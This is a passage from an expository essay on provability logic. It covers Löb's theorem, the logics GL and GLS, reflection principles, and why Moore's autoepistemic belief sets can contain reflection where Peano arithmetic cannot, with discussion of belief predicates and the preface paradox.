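The first eight lines hold for any P, because the proof doesn't use the assumption until line 9. Line 10 is the right-hand side of line 1, so PA proves ψ and can then prove that ψ is provable.

The converse is trivial, since □P → P follows from P by propositional logic. So PA proves □P → P for exactly the sentences P that it proves.

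Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence H equivalent to its own provability is provable. If PA proves H ↔ □H, then it proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

PA can also carry out the proof of Löb's theorem, which is why Löb's axiom belongs in GL. The axiom means that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. The same restriction applies to GL. If GL proves □P → P, then necessitation gives □(□P → P), Löb's axiom gives □P, and modus ponens gives P.

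### The second incompleteness theorem

Let P be ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA does not prove a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves ¬□⊥, then it proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

If PA is consistent, it cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable. A contradiction implies every sentence Q, so PA proves □⊥ → □Q, and therefore ¬□Q → ¬□⊥. If PA proved ¬□Q for some Q, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. For example, if PA is consistent, 0 = 1 is unprovable, but PA does not prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable.

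We can also derive Löb's theorem from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that PA does not prove P. Then PA + ¬P is consistent, so it does not prove its own consistency. PA + ¬P is inconsistent exactly when PA proves P, so its consistency is equivalent to ¬□P. PA + ¬P therefore does not prove ¬□P, which means that PA does not prove ¬P → ¬□P, or equivalently □P → P.

Both theorems depend on the derivability conditions, and some ways of expressing provability in arithmetic do not satisfy all three. J. Barkley Rosser's version counts P as provable if some number codes a proof of P and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬P. If PA is consistent, this picks out the same sentences as ordinary provability. But PA can prove that ⊥ is not provable in Rosser's sense. Some number n codes a PA proof of ¬⊥, and PA can prove that no number up to n codes a proof of ⊥. Any proof of ⊥ would therefore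 have a code larger than n and would not count.

I don't think this gives PA much reason to trust itself. Rosser's definition disqualifies a proof of a contradiction without showing that none exists. The natural question is still whether PA can prove ordinary ¬□⊥, and it cannot if it is consistent.

### A world that accesses nothing

GL also has a possible-worlds semantics. A frame consists of a nonempty set of worlds and a relation that determines which worlds each world can access. □P is true at a world when P is true at every world it can access.

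A frame makes Löb's axiom true at every world, whatever truth values the atoms have, exactly when it meets two conditions. The accessibility relation must be transitive, so if one world accesses a second and the second accesses a third, the first also accesses the third. There must also be no infinite sequence of worlds in which each accesses the next. This rules out a world that accesses itself, since repeating that world would give such a sequence.

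Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL proves every formula that is true throughout all such frames. A counterexample with one world is enough to show that GL does not prove □p → p. Let the world access nothing, and let p be false there. Then □p is true, since there is no accessible world where p is false, and so □p → p is false.

If the same world accesses itself, □p → p becomes true but Löb's axiom fails:

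| The one world, with p false | □p | □p → p | □(□p → p) | Löb's axiom for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accesses nothing | true | false | true | true |
| accesses itself | false | true | true | false |

A frame guarantees reflection (□p → p) only if every world accesses itself. If some world does not, we can make p false there and true everywhere else, so □p is true at that world but p is false. No world in GL's frames accesses itself, so none of these frames guarantees reflection.

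A world that accesses nothing makes □⊥ true. In arithmetical terms, it represents a situation in which PA proves a contradiction. If PA is consistent, no such proof exists, but PA cannot prove this.

Solovay's proof turns models like this one into sentences of arithmetic. If GL does not prove a formula, the formula is false at the root of some finite tree of worlds. Solovay added a new world 0 below the root and defined a function that starts at 0 and goes through the numbers in order. If a number codes a PA proof that the function will not end at some world w, and w is accessible from the function's current world, the function moves to w. Because the tree is finite and the function never moves back, it eventually stops.

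The function can end at a world other than 0 only if PA proves that it does not end at that world. If all PA's theorems are true, the function therefore stays at 0. But PA cannot prove that the function stays at 0, and for each world, it is consistent with PA that the function ends there. Solovay replaced each atom with the sentence "the function ends at a world of the original tree where this atom is true", and showed that PA does not prove the resulting translation of the formula.

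In the one-world model, p is true nowhere in the original tree, so we replace p with ⊥. The formula □p → p then becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is the consistency statement again.

Logicians have since found other proofs. *Solovay's completeness without fixed points* (2017) avoids the self-referential sentences that earlier proofs needed. Becker and Sierra Miranda (2026), in *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search*, start from a failed search for a proof instead of a possible-worlds model. They treat the search as a game between a player who tries to prove the formula and one who tries to refute it. If the formula has no proof, the refuter has a winning strategy in the form of a finite tree, which arithmetic can represent.

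### Reflection as truth, as a rule and as a schema

The fact that PA does not prove □P → P does not imply that □P → P might be false, or that we can't rely on PA when it proves □P.

Suppose PA is arithmetically sound, so that all its theorems are true. Then every instance of □P → P is true. If PA proves P, then P is true, so the conditional is true. If PA does not prove P, then □P is false, so the conditional is also true.

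This argument does not work for PA. If PA proves P, it also proves □P → P. If it does not prove P, the argument requires ¬□P, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent. PA also cannot express in a single sentence that all its theorems are true, because Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth.

The rule "from a proof of □P, infer P" is safe for GL, however, because GL proves P whenever it proves □P. To see this, suppose that GL does not prove P. Then P is false at the root of some finite tree. Below the root, add a new world that accesses every world in the tree. The larger tree is still a frame for GL, and □P is false at the new world because P is false at the old root. So GL does not prove □P either.

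PA satisfies the rule if it is sound. If PA proves □P, then □P is true, which means PA proves P. This argument uses only part of PA's soundness, namely that PA proves no false sentence of the form "some number has this checkable property". Saitou and Noguchi call the rule Kreisel's condition and describe it as the syntactic counterpart of this limited soundness.

Consistency alone is not enough. Let T be PA with the extra axiom □⊥, where □ refers to provability in PA. If PA is consistent, so is T, because otherwise PA would prove ¬□⊥. Every proof in PA is also a proof in T, so T proves the false statement that T is inconsistent. Anyone who applied the rule to T would then infer a contradiction that T does not prove.

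The rule lets us infer P only after we have proved □P. The schema □P → P would be stronger, since we could use it in a proof after merely assuming □P. Necessitation is likewise weaker than the schema P → □P. Whenever PA proves P, it proves □P, but it does not prove every instance of P → □P, and some instances are false if PA is sound.

PA cannot even prove in general that the rule is safe. That would require proving □□P → □P for every P. When P is ⊥, this becomes □□⊥ → □⊥, and by Löb's theorem PA would prove □⊥. If PA is sound, it does not prove □⊥, because □⊥ is false.

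### The logic of true provability statements

GL describes what PA can prove about provability. Solovay also found the logic of what is true about provability in PA, called GLS or S. Assuming PA is sound, a modal formula belongs to GLS if and only if all its arithmetical interpretations are true.

GLS contains every theorem of GL, every instance of □P → P, and whatever follows from these by modus ponens. It contains ¬□⊥, because PA is consistent. It also contains ¬□¬□⊥, which means PA does not prove its own consistency.

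GLS drops necessitation, the rule that infers □P from P. The sentence ¬□⊥ is true, but PA does not prove it, so □¬□⊥ is false. Necessitation would therefore infer a falsehood from a truth, and adding it to GLS would make the logic inconsistent. Japaridze and de Jongh (1998), in *The Logic of Provability*, classify GLS as a nonnormal modal logic because normal ones have this rule.

GLS includes infinitely many instances of reflection, but we need only finitely many to test a given formula. MIT course notes also titled *The Logic of Provability* present Solovay's test. For each subformula of the form □B, we write down □B → B. The formula belongs to GLS exactly when we can derive it in GL from these assumptions.

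For example, p → □p would mean that every arithmetical truth is provable. Its only subformula that begins with □ is □p, so p → □p belongs to GLS only if GL proves (□p → p) → (p → □p). This implication fails in a model with two worlds, where the first accesses the second and p is true at the first but false at the second. At the first world □p is false, so □p → p is true and p → □p is false. Therefore p → □p does not belong to GLS, and some arithmetical sentence is true but unprovable in PA, which is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

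A person convinced that PA is sound can accept all of GLS. But that conviction goes beyond what PA proves, and the □ in GLS still refers to proofs in PA, not to everything the person accepts.

### Consistency, local reflection and uniform reflection

The schema □P → P, with one instance for each sentence P, is known as local reflection. Frittaion (2024), in *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic*, considers it alongside two other principles that we can add to a theory to obtain a stronger one. In the case of PA, the three are:

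| Principle | Formula | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | ¬□⊥ | PA does not prove a contradiction |
| Local reflection | □P → P, for each sentence P | if PA proves P, then P |
| Uniform reflection | ∀x(□P(x) → P(x)), for each formula P(x) | for every number, if PA proves that it has the property P, then it does |

Consistency is the instance of local reflection in which P is ⊥, and it implies some of the other instances. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and PA can verify this by calculation. If PA also proved the conjecture, it would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent and proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true, and PA can carry out this argument once we add ¬□⊥ as an axiom.

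PA's consistency does not yield every instance of □P → P. Let P be □⊥, so that the instance is □□⊥ → □⊥, "if PA proves that it is inconsistent, then it is inconsistent". Take two worlds again, where the first accesses the second and the second accesses nothing. At the second world □⊥ is true, because it accesses nothing. At the first world □□⊥ is therefore true, but □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at the second. So ¬□⊥ is true at the first world and □□⊥ → □⊥ is false there. By Solovay's theorem, PA cannot derive this instance from its own consistency.

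Beklemishev (1995), in *Iterated local reflection versus iterated consistency*, measured how much stronger local reflection is than consistency. Suppose we add to PA the statement that PA is consistent, then the statement that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on through every finite stage. PA with local reflection added just once proves the same sentences of the form "every number has this checkable property" as all those stages together. Goldbach's conjecture has this form. More generally, α rounds of local reflection prove the same sentences of this form as ω^α rounds of consistency, where ω is the first infinite ordinal.

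Uniform reflection is stronger still, because it covers all numbers in one statement. Let P(x) be "x does not code a proof of ⊥". PA can prove ∀x □P(x) by cases. If x does not code a proof of ⊥, PA can prove this by calculation. If x does code one, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including P(x). Uniform reflection then gives ∀x P(x), which is PA's consistency. PA can prove P(n) for each particular number n, but if it is consistent it cannot prove ∀x P(x). GL has no variables for numbers, so its language can express consistency and the instances of local reflection, but not uniform reflection.

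A stronger theory can prove the reflection schema of a weaker one. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, for example, proves the schema for PA by defining arithmetical truth and proving that all of PA's theorems are true. Löb's theorem also applies to the stronger theory, so if that theory is consistent, it cannot prove every instance of its own reflection schema.

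## Why the belief set can have what provability logic cannot

A stable belief set contains every instance of reflection, while PA proves only the instances for its own theorems, even though L and □ obey many of the same rules. They differ because the agent cannot form a sentence in Moore's language about its own belief in that same sentence, and because the agent knows what it does not believe.

### Three principles that conflict

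Consider three principles about □:

- reflection, which is every instance of □P → P
- necessitation, the rule that infers □P from P
- Löb's axiom, □(□P → P) → □P

No consistent system that allows modus ponens can have all three. Let P be any formula:

1. Reflection gives □P → P.
2. Necessitation turns this into □(□P → P).
3. Löb's axiom then gives □P.
4. Reflection gives P.

Since P could be anything, the system proves every formula. If we drop any one of the principles, the other two are compatible, and we have already met an example of each case:

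| System | Reflection | Necessitation | Löb's axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GL, what PA proves about provability | no | yes | yes |
| GLS, what is true about provability in PA | yes | no | yes |
| A consistent stable belief set, with L for □ | yes | yes | no |

The derivation uses reflection only for the formula P itself. A system with necessitation and Löb's axiom therefore can't accept reflection for any formula it does not prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when P is ⊥, the reflection formula □⊥ → ⊥ would lead to a contradiction with Löb's axiom. The contradiction also depends on necessitation, since GLS contains both □⊥ → ⊥ and Löb's axiom and is consistent.

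### How the agent rejects Löb's axiom

For beliefs, Löb's axiom becomes L(LP → P) → LP, which means that if I believe I would be right to believe P, then I do believe P. This is an odd thing to expect of anybody, since someone with no opinion about whether it will rain tomorrow may still trust her own judgment about rain.

Moore's agent is in the same position as this person with respect to every formula it does not believe. Let T be a consistent stable set that does not contain P.

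1. T contains LP → P, as every stable set does, so it contains L(LP → P).
2. T lacks P, so it contains ¬LP.
3. T therefore contains L(LP → P) ∧ ¬LP, which is the negation of Löb's axiom for P.

If T contains P, it also contains LP, and Löb's axiom for P follows. So the agent accepts Löb's axiom for exactly the formulas it believes and rejects it for all others. It is right in every case because each instance of the axiom concerns only the agent's own beliefs, and a consistent stable agent makes no mistakes about those.

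The same difference appears in the possible-worlds models of the two logics. In GL's frames, no world accesses itself. In Moore's models, W is the set of worlds the agent considers possible, and every world in W accesses all of W, including itself. If the agent has wrongly ruled out the actual world, that world accesses W but not itself, so LP → P can be false there. The agent still believes LP → P, because it holds throughout W.

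### The missing line in Löb's proof

Löb's proof shows that Löb's axiom holds for any theory that meets certain conditions, and PA meets them. The belief set does not meet all of these conditions, so the next step is to check which ones it fails.

L satisfies all three derivability conditions used in the proof. If P is in T, so is LP. T contains L(P → Q) → (LP → LQ), because an agent that believes P → Q and P also believes Q. T contains LP → LLP, because an agent that believes P also believes LP.

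The argument otherwise needed only a sentence ψ provably equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then P", and Gödel's diagonal lemma supplied one. Suppose a stable set T contained ψ ↔ (Lψ → P) for some formula ψ.

1. If T lacked ψ, it would contain ¬Lψ. Then Lψ → P would follow, and so would ψ. So T must contain ψ.
2. T therefore contains Lψ, and by the equivalence it contains Lψ → P.
3. P follows, so P is in T.

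In PA, the diagonal lemma provides such a ψ for every P, but in a consistent stable set, such a ψ exists only if the agent believes P. For example, an agent with no opinion about rain does not take any formula to be equivalent to "if I believe this formula, it will rain".

Moore's language makes this possible because L is an operator that attaches directly to a formula to form a longer one. Lp contains p, and LLp contains Lp. No formula is a proper part of itself, so no formula can express the agent's belief in that same formula. In arithmetic, □ applies to code numbers instead, so the diagonal lemma can produce a sentence that describes its own code number without containing itself.

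### Imitating self-reference with premises

Moore's language can't refer to its own sentences, but a premise can link an atom to the agent's belief in that atom. Such a premise resembles the self-referential sentences of arithmetic closely enough for us to compare the two.

Carla's friends, who earlier promised her a party if she did not expect one, now promise her a party if and only if she does not expect it. If p means that there will be a party, her premise is p ↔ ¬Lp. This premise resembles Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability.

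The premise p ↔ Lp imitates Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability. It combines the two earlier premises about Moore's older brother, p → Lp and Lp → p.

In the last case, which is modeled on ψ, the party is outdoors and will go ahead unless both Carla expects it and the weather is bad. If q means that the weather will be good, her premise is p ↔ (Lp → q).

We can settle all three cases with the possible-worlds test, W = D(W), where D(W) contains the worlds in which the premises hold when W determines what the agent believes. Each premise contains only one L-formula, Lp, so we need only two calculations for each. If we assume that Lp is true, p must be true in every world in D(W), and if we assume that Lp is false, p must be false in at least one.

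| Premises | D(W) if Lp is true | D(W) if Lp is false | Stable expansions | Counterpart in PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬Lp | worlds where p is false | worlds where p is true | none | Gödel's sentence, which PA neither proves nor refutes |
| p ↔ Lp | worlds where p is true | worlds where p is false | two, one with p and one with ¬p | Henkin's sentence, which PA proves |
| p ↔ (Lp → q) | worlds where p and q are both true or both false | worlds where p is true | none | ψ, which PA proves only if it proves the sentence in place of q |
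| p ↔ (Lp → q), and q | the world where both are true | the world where both are true | one, with p and q | ψ, which PA proves if it proves the sentence in place of q |

(The entry for Gödel's sentence assumes that PA is sound.)

In the first row, each assumption about Lp refutes itself, so Carla can't accept this premise and remain a consistent ideal reasoner. With her original premise, ¬Lp → p, she could at least have believed in the party without support, but that belief would contradict the new premise.

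The third row shows how Löb's argument applies to an agent. If Carla doesn't expect the party, it will go ahead whatever the weather, so she should expect it. But if she does expect it, whether it goes ahead depends on the weather, and she knows nothing about the weather. The argument about ψ shows that any stable set containing her premise also contains q. She could therefore accept the premise and remain an ideal reasoner only by believing, without evidence, that the weather will be good, and that belief would be unsound. The last row shows that a reliable forecast of good weather removes the difficulty.

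PA's own version of the first premise does not lead to a contradiction, because PA does not prove ¬□φ for the sentences φ it fails to prove. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Gödel's sentence G, so ¬□G is true. An agent that did not believe G would believe ¬LG and infer G. PA does not prove ¬□G, so it does not derive G this way.

The contrast holds more generally, because self-reference of this kind always has exactly one solution in GL, up to provable equivalence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved this independently in 1975. If p occurs only inside a □ in a formula A(p), then GL proves B ↔ A(B) for some formula B without p, and any two such formulas are provably equivalent in GL. The solution for Gödel's sentence is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. For Henkin's sentence it is any tautology, and for ψ it is □q → q.

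With L in place of □, there may be no solution or more than one. Setting P to ⊥ in the argument about ψ shows that no consistent stable set contains ψ ↔ ¬Lψ for any formula ψ. But the agent accepts ψ ↔ Lψ for every formula ψ that it believes or whose negation it believes, so a tautology and a contradiction are both solutions.

The imitation is imperfect in one way that favours the agent, because Carla's premises are claims about the world that she can decline to accept. A reasoner that accepts PA is committed to the equivalences for G, Henkin's sentence and ψ, since they are theorems of PA.

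### A predicate for belief

An agent would lose this option if its language had a predicate for belief instead of an operator. A predicate Bel applies to names of sentences, and a name can be shorter than the sentence it names. In a note to his paper, Moore imagined a name p that denotes the sentence Bel(p), which then means "I believe this sentence". The agent's beliefs about the outside world would not determine whether it believes that sentence. Two agents could then have the same objective beliefs but different belief sets, so Moore's Theorem 2 would fail.

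We don't need to introduce such a name by hand, because a language that can describe its own sentences and the substitution of one expression for another can already form sentences that refer to themselves. The philosopher W. V. Quine devised an example in English, which we can adapt to belief: "yields a sentence that I do not believe when preceded by its own quotation" yields a sentence that I do not believe when preceded by its own quotation. If we put the quoted phrase after its own quotation, we get that whole sentence back. Arithmetic can do the same using numbers as codes for expressions.

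Suppose the agent's belief set T contains b ↔ ¬Bel(b), meaning that b is true exactly when the agent does not believe it. Stability requires T to contain Bel(P) whenever it contains P, and ¬Bel(P) whenever it does not.

1. If T lacked b, it would contain ¬Bel(b), and b would follow. So T contains b.
2. T therefore contains Bel(b).
3. By the equivalence, T also contains ¬Bel(b), so it is inconsistent.

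Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, proved this for what he called fully introspective theories. The proof doesn't use reflection, so it doesn't assume that the agent trusts itself. Even without that assumption, a consistent agent with a belief predicate and enough arithmetic to construct b cannot know its own beliefs perfectly.

Giving up negative introspection would not save reflection. Perlis restates a theorem from 1963 in which Richard Montague showed that an arithmetical theory with such a predicate can't consistently have both reflection and necessitation. We can use the same b:

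1. Reflection gives Bel(b) → b, and b implies ¬Bel(b). So Bel(b) implies its own negation, and the theory proves ¬Bel(b).
2. By the equivalence, it proves b.
3. Necessitation gives Bel(b), which is a contradiction.

Reflection and necessitation conflict for an operator only if Löb's axiom is also present. If a predicate that can form b replaces the operator, they conflict even without that axiom, so lacking it, as Moore's agent does, no longer avoids the conflict.

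In 1980, Richmond Thomason proved a related result about belief. His agent believes arithmetic and all valid sentences, and it draws the consequences of its beliefs. If it believes P, it believes that it believes P, and it believes every instance of Bel(P) → P. An agent that meets these conditions believes every sentence. The conditions describe only what the agent believes, so an observer could describe the agent consistently even though its beliefs are inconsistent.

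These theorems don't rule out every use of a predicate. Perlis thought an agent could have good grounds for believing "if I believe I have an elder brother, then I have an elder brother". By Löb's theorem, a theory can prove this for its own provability predicate only if it proves that the brother exists. But Perlis showed that we can consistently add both Bel(P) → P and P → Bel(P) for every sentence P that does not contain Bel. If we take any model of the original theory and interpret Bel(P) as "P is true in this model", both conditionals hold for every such P. The sentence b causes no trouble because it contains Bel, so the added axioms don't apply to it.

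The restriction is severe for an agent that reflects on itself, which may want to form beliefs about its beliefs about its beliefs. Moore's operator allows such nesting to any depth.

### Operators in a richer language

Perlis wrote his paper partly to oppose the view, encouraged by Montague's theorem, that operators are safe and predicates are not. He argued that a reasoner with ordinary common sense must be able to discuss its own sentences. It should understand a remark such as "if you had said 'John' and not 'Mr Smith', I would have known who you meant". It should also be able to think that one of its beliefs is false. Moore's agent can't express that thought in general, because its language has no way to say "some belief of mine".

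Perlis therefore added a substitution operator, Sub, to modal logic. Sub(P, Q, A) is equivalent to the formula we get by replacing every occurrence of A in P except the last with Q. Let S be ¬Sub(P, P, P). Replacing the first two P's in S with S gives ¬Sub(S, S, P), so Sub(S, S, P) is equivalent to its own negation.

This contradiction is real, but it is a version of the liar paradox and doesn't involve L. The natural response is to blame Sub. Another of Perlis's results is more relevant to belief. He took a restricted form of substitution that he had shown to be consistent in ordinary first-order logic and added it to S5. The combination was inconsistent because it produced a formula equivalent to the claim that the agent does not know that formula. Reflection and necessitation then led to a contradiction, as in Montague's theorem. A consistent stable set can't contain such an equivalence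 either, by the argument about ψ.

Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. The paradox in his title, due to David Kaplan and Montague, concerns a sentence equivalent to the claim that nobody knows it. Grim started from Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory with the basic facts about addition and multiplication but no induction. He added quantifiers over propositions and gave every formula a code that is a sentence, rather than a number as in Gödel's coding, so that an operator can apply to it. He also added a way to represent applying a formula to its own code.

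The diagonal lemma then holds for operators. For every formula B(q) with one propositional variable, some sentence is provably equivalent to B applied to that sentence's code. Grim proved that the basic system is consistent if Robinson arithmetic is. The paradox arises when we add a knowledge operator with the usual principles.

One might object that an operator that works on codes is really a predicate. Grim anticipated this and answered that, if so, the line between operators and predicates is less clear than people had supposed. He also cited earlier work by Brian Skyrms, Tyler Burge and others in which predicates with limited expressive power avoid the paradox. He concluded that the paradox depends on how much the language can express, whatever its grammar.

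I think Grim is right, and that this qualifies Moore's explanation. L is safe in Moore's language because it is an operator and because the language has no sentence codes or substitution device. Adding arithmetic does not by itself make L unsafe. The agent could then refer to a sentence by its code number, but L attaches only to sentences, so the agent still couldn't express "I do not believe the sentence with this number".

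### An agent that believes arithmetic

We can test this with an agent whose premises are the axioms of PA. Its language contains the sentences of arithmetic, and L can precede any complete sentence. Stability now requires the agent's beliefs to be closed under first-order logic, which includes reasoning with quantifiers.

Let W contain all the models of PA, and let the agent believe whatever is true in all of them. By the completeness theorem for first-order logic, its beliefs about numbers are exactly the theorems of PA. If PA is consistent, so is the agent. It believes LP → P for every P, but it believes □P → P only when P is a theorem of PA. It believes ¬L⊥ ("I do not believe a contradiction") but does not believe ¬□⊥ ("PA does not prove a contradiction").

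This agent believes a sentence of arithmetic exactly when PA proves it, but the agent does not know this. If PA does not prove a sentence P, the agent believes ¬LP but cannot infer ¬□P.

The agent can also be given the premise □⊥ → L⊥ ("if PA proves a contradiction, I believe one"), which is true of the agent because it accepts everything that PA proves. It can then infer ¬□⊥ from ¬L⊥, so it comes to believe that PA is consistent. Its beliefs about numbers become the theorems of PA with ¬□⊥ as an extra axiom. The symbol □ still refers to PA, so it no longer describes everything the agent believes about numbers.

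Perlis described this pattern in general terms. When a reasoner learns in full how it reaches its conclusions, the new information changes it, so it has learned "what it was, not what it is". The agent avoids contradiction because L always refers to its current beliefs, which no sentence of arithmetic does.

### Knowing what one does not believe

Negative introspection requires T to contain ¬LP whenever it lacks P. This gives T the instances of reflection that PA can't prove, because ¬LP implies LP → P. If PA is consistent, it can't prove ¬□P for any P, so it can't obtain these instances in the same way.

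If PA does not prove Goldbach's conjecture, the agent that starts from PA's axioms believes "I do not believe Goldbach's conjecture". A mathematician who wanted to write down that belief would first have to find out that PA has no proof of the conjecture.

A computer can list the theorems of PA by going through all possible proofs in order, but it can't list the agent's beliefs. Perlis stated without proof that no algorithm can list the theorems of a consistent, fully introspective reasoner that knows enough arithmetic. We can derive the corresponding result for Moore's agent. Let T be a consistent stable set that contains the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, and suppose some algorithm lists all of T.

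1. To find out whether a sentence P is in T, run the algorithm and wait for LP or ¬LP.
2. One of them must appear, because a stable set contains LP or ¬LP for every P.
3. Since T is consistent, LP appears only if P is in T, and ¬LP appears only if P is not in T.
4. So we could always decide whether P is in T. In particular, we could decide which sentences of arithmetic it contains.

The sentences of arithmetic in T form a consistent extension of Robinson arithmetic, and by a standard result no algorithm can decide membership in such an extension. Any calculation that settles a yes-or-no question about a number can be carried out in Robinson arithmetic. So if an algorithm could decide which sentences of arithmetic are in T, there would be a formula D(x) such that Robinson arithmetic proves D for the code of every sentence in T and ¬D for the code of every other sentence. The diagonal lemma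 would then give a sentence b of arithmetic equivalent to "D is false of b's code".

- If b is in T, then T contains "D is true of b's code", which contradicts b.
- If b is not in T, then T contains "D is false of b's code", and b follows, so b is in T after all.

Either way we have a contradiction, so no algorithm can list T.

This is the same argument that ruled out the belief predicate. If a computer could list the agent's beliefs, arithmetic would contain a formula D that worked as a belief predicate for sentences about numbers, and b would be a sentence about the agent's own beliefs. So even though L is an operator, the agent's knowledge of arithmetic would bring self-reference back if negative introspection were computable.

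The result depends on arithmetic. The agent reasoning about its older brother has only finitely many worlds to consider, so a computer can find out whether the agent believes a formula by checking it in each world the agent considers possible.

A reasoner can have reflection even if a computer can list all its beliefs. One example is PA with the axiom LP → P added for every sentence P and a rule that lets the reasoner infer LP whenever it has derived P. If PA is consistent, so is this system, because deleting every L from a derivation leaves an ordinary derivation in PA. Each added axiom becomes P → P, and each step from P to LP becomes a repetition of P.

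This reasoner accepts every instance of reflection, including ¬L⊥, and also has necessitation. If it is consistent, it correctly believes that it does not believe a contradiction. However, it must assume reflection, whereas Moore's agent derives it. It also can't believe ¬LP for every P that it fails to derive, since its beliefs would then form a consistent stable set that a computer could list.

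## Whether soundness amounts to self-trust

Suppose an agent holds a consistent stable expansion of its premises. A short argument concludes that it trusts itself and is right to do so:

1. The agent is sound, so its beliefs are true if its premises are.
2. The agent believes LP → P for every formula P, so it takes each of its beliefs to be true.
3. The agent therefore trusts itself, and rightly.

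The argument is better than it may look, because the formulas LP → P are among the agent's beliefs and soundness applies to them too. Soundness therefore guarantees that if the premises are true, every instance of the schema is true.

An agent is sound when its premises support its beliefs, and it accepts the schema Lφ → φ ("if I believe φ, then φ") when its beliefs are stable. The empty belief set is sound but contains no instance of the schema. Konolige's agent, which believes p on the premise p ∨ q, accepts every instance but is unsound. An agent that is both sound and stable trusts itself and has beliefs that deserve some trust, but it would trust itself just as much if its beliefs were unsound.

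### Risk that stays with the premises

Every belief set T is sound with respect to itself, because when the premises are T, any interpretation that makes them all true makes all of T true. An agent can therefore become sound by treating all its beliefs as premises. A man who is convinced that his neighbours are spying on him can take this and everything else he believes as premises. If he reasons well, he is sound and accepts LP → P for every P, but few people would say that he is right to trust himself.

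One reply is that soundness was meant only as a test of the reasoning, not of the premises. A shop owner can trust her accountant's arithmetic without trusting the receipts, and the arithmetic is still worth getting right. Konolige's agent fails this test even when p is true.

The reply is fair, but the agent's self-trust extends to its premises. They are among its beliefs, so for each premise α it accepts Lα → α. Soundness guarantees only that α is true if all the premises, including α, are true. The agent therefore trusts its premises as firmly as its conclusions, although soundness gives it no reason to.

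Another objection is that only an outside observer can recognize the guarantee. Moore proved his theorems about belief sets from outside the agent's language, which cannot express them. Adding Levesque's operator N would let the agent tell that it is sound, but its soundness does not depend on having N.

Israel's 1985 paper suggests an answer, although he was discussing knowledge. Many philosophers have accepted that whoever knows something knows that she knows it, or KP → KKP, where KP means "I know P". In the logic Israel was discussing, this schema is equivalent to the rule that if KP → Q is a theorem, so is KP → KQ.

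- The rule gives the schema if we take Q to be KP, since KP → KP is a tautology.
- The schema gives the rule because knowledge is closed under consequence. If KP → Q is a theorem, KKP implies KQ, and KP implies KKP.

Suppose Nadia knows from a timetable that her train leaves at six. If the timetable were out of date, she would not know this. If we build that principle into the logic, the rule implies that she must also know that the timetable is current. She would also have to rule out everything else that would undermine her knowledge, so she would hardly ever know anything. Israel thought that sceptics usually rely on this trick.

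He preferred the view that knowledge requires a suitable connection, probably causal, between a belief and the fact it concerns. Nadia can have that connection without knowing that she has it. Similarly, an agent's beliefs can be well supported even if the agent cannot show that they are. This seems a good answer to the complaint about the observer, but it explains how beliefs can be trustworthy, not what it is for the agent to trust them.

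### A book with a mistake in it

Moore's language has an instance of LP → P for every formula, but no formula that means "all my beliefs are true". An agent might accept every instance and still doubt the general claim, as the author of a long book does in the preface paradox, which Israel credits to D. C. Makinson.

Suppose a historian has checked all 300 claims in her book and believes each of them. She writes in the preface that some errors surely remain, as an honest author should. But if she believed everything that follows from her beliefs, as Moore's ideal agent does, she would also believe the conjunction of all 300 claims. That contradicts the preface, so such an agent could not write it and remain consistent.

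Israel considered what happens if the author's confession covers all of her beliefs, including the confession itself. Let e mean "at least one of my beliefs is false", and suppose she believes e.

1. If e is false, then she has a false belief, namely e. But then e is true.
2. So e must be true, which means that she has a false belief.
3. That belief cannot be e, so one of her other beliefs is false.

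Admitting that she may have made a mistake seems to guarantee that she made one somewhere else. If all her other beliefs were true, the admission, e, would be true exactly when it was false. Israel concluded that nobody can believe e without having some other false belief, and he added that something had plainly gone wrong.

We can avoid the circle by restricting e to objective beliefs, those that do not mention the agent's own beliefs. If the language of Moore's agent contained e, the agent would then believe ¬e, because in every world it considers possible, all of its objective beliefs are true and e is false.

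The agent would therefore accept the general claim if it could express it. This answers the objection that it accepts only the instances, but it also makes the agent harder to compare with the historian. The historian thinks she has probably made a mistake somewhere, while the agent considers no world possible in which it has made one.

Degrees of belief explain how the historian can reasonably be almost sure of each claim while also being almost sure that the book contains an error. If she is 99 per cent confident of each claim, and the claims are independent, the probability that all 300 are true is about 5 per cent.

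However, beliefs of this kind do not behave like L. Suppose she believes whatever she considers more than 90 per cent likely. The conjunction of ten of her claims has a probability of about 90.4 per cent, so she believes it, but adding an eleventh lowers the probability to about 89.5 per cent, which is below her threshold. Moore's agent believes the conjunction of any of its beliefs. Israel was uneasy about this assumption and gave it as a reason for doubting the standard modal logic on which he built his own system.

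A more natural reading of LP is therefore "I am certain of P" or "I treat P as settled". If several claims each have probability 1, so does their conjunction. On this reading, LP → P seems less arrogant, because nobody can treat P as settled while leaving open that P is false. But the historian is certain of very little in this sense, so Moore's model would apply to only a small part of what she believes.

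### Declining to endorse one's own beliefs

Israel thought the schema L(LP → P), which reads "I believe that if I believe P, then P", was arrogant, and he left it out of his logic. But his agents still accept LP → P for every P they believe, because it follows from P and they believe all the consequences of their beliefs.

Israel's rejection of the schema LP → P makes a difference only for formulas the agent does not believe. Moore's agent accepts the schema for these formulas because it knows it does not believe them. Israel denied that people always know this about themselves, so his disagreement with Moore is about introspection.

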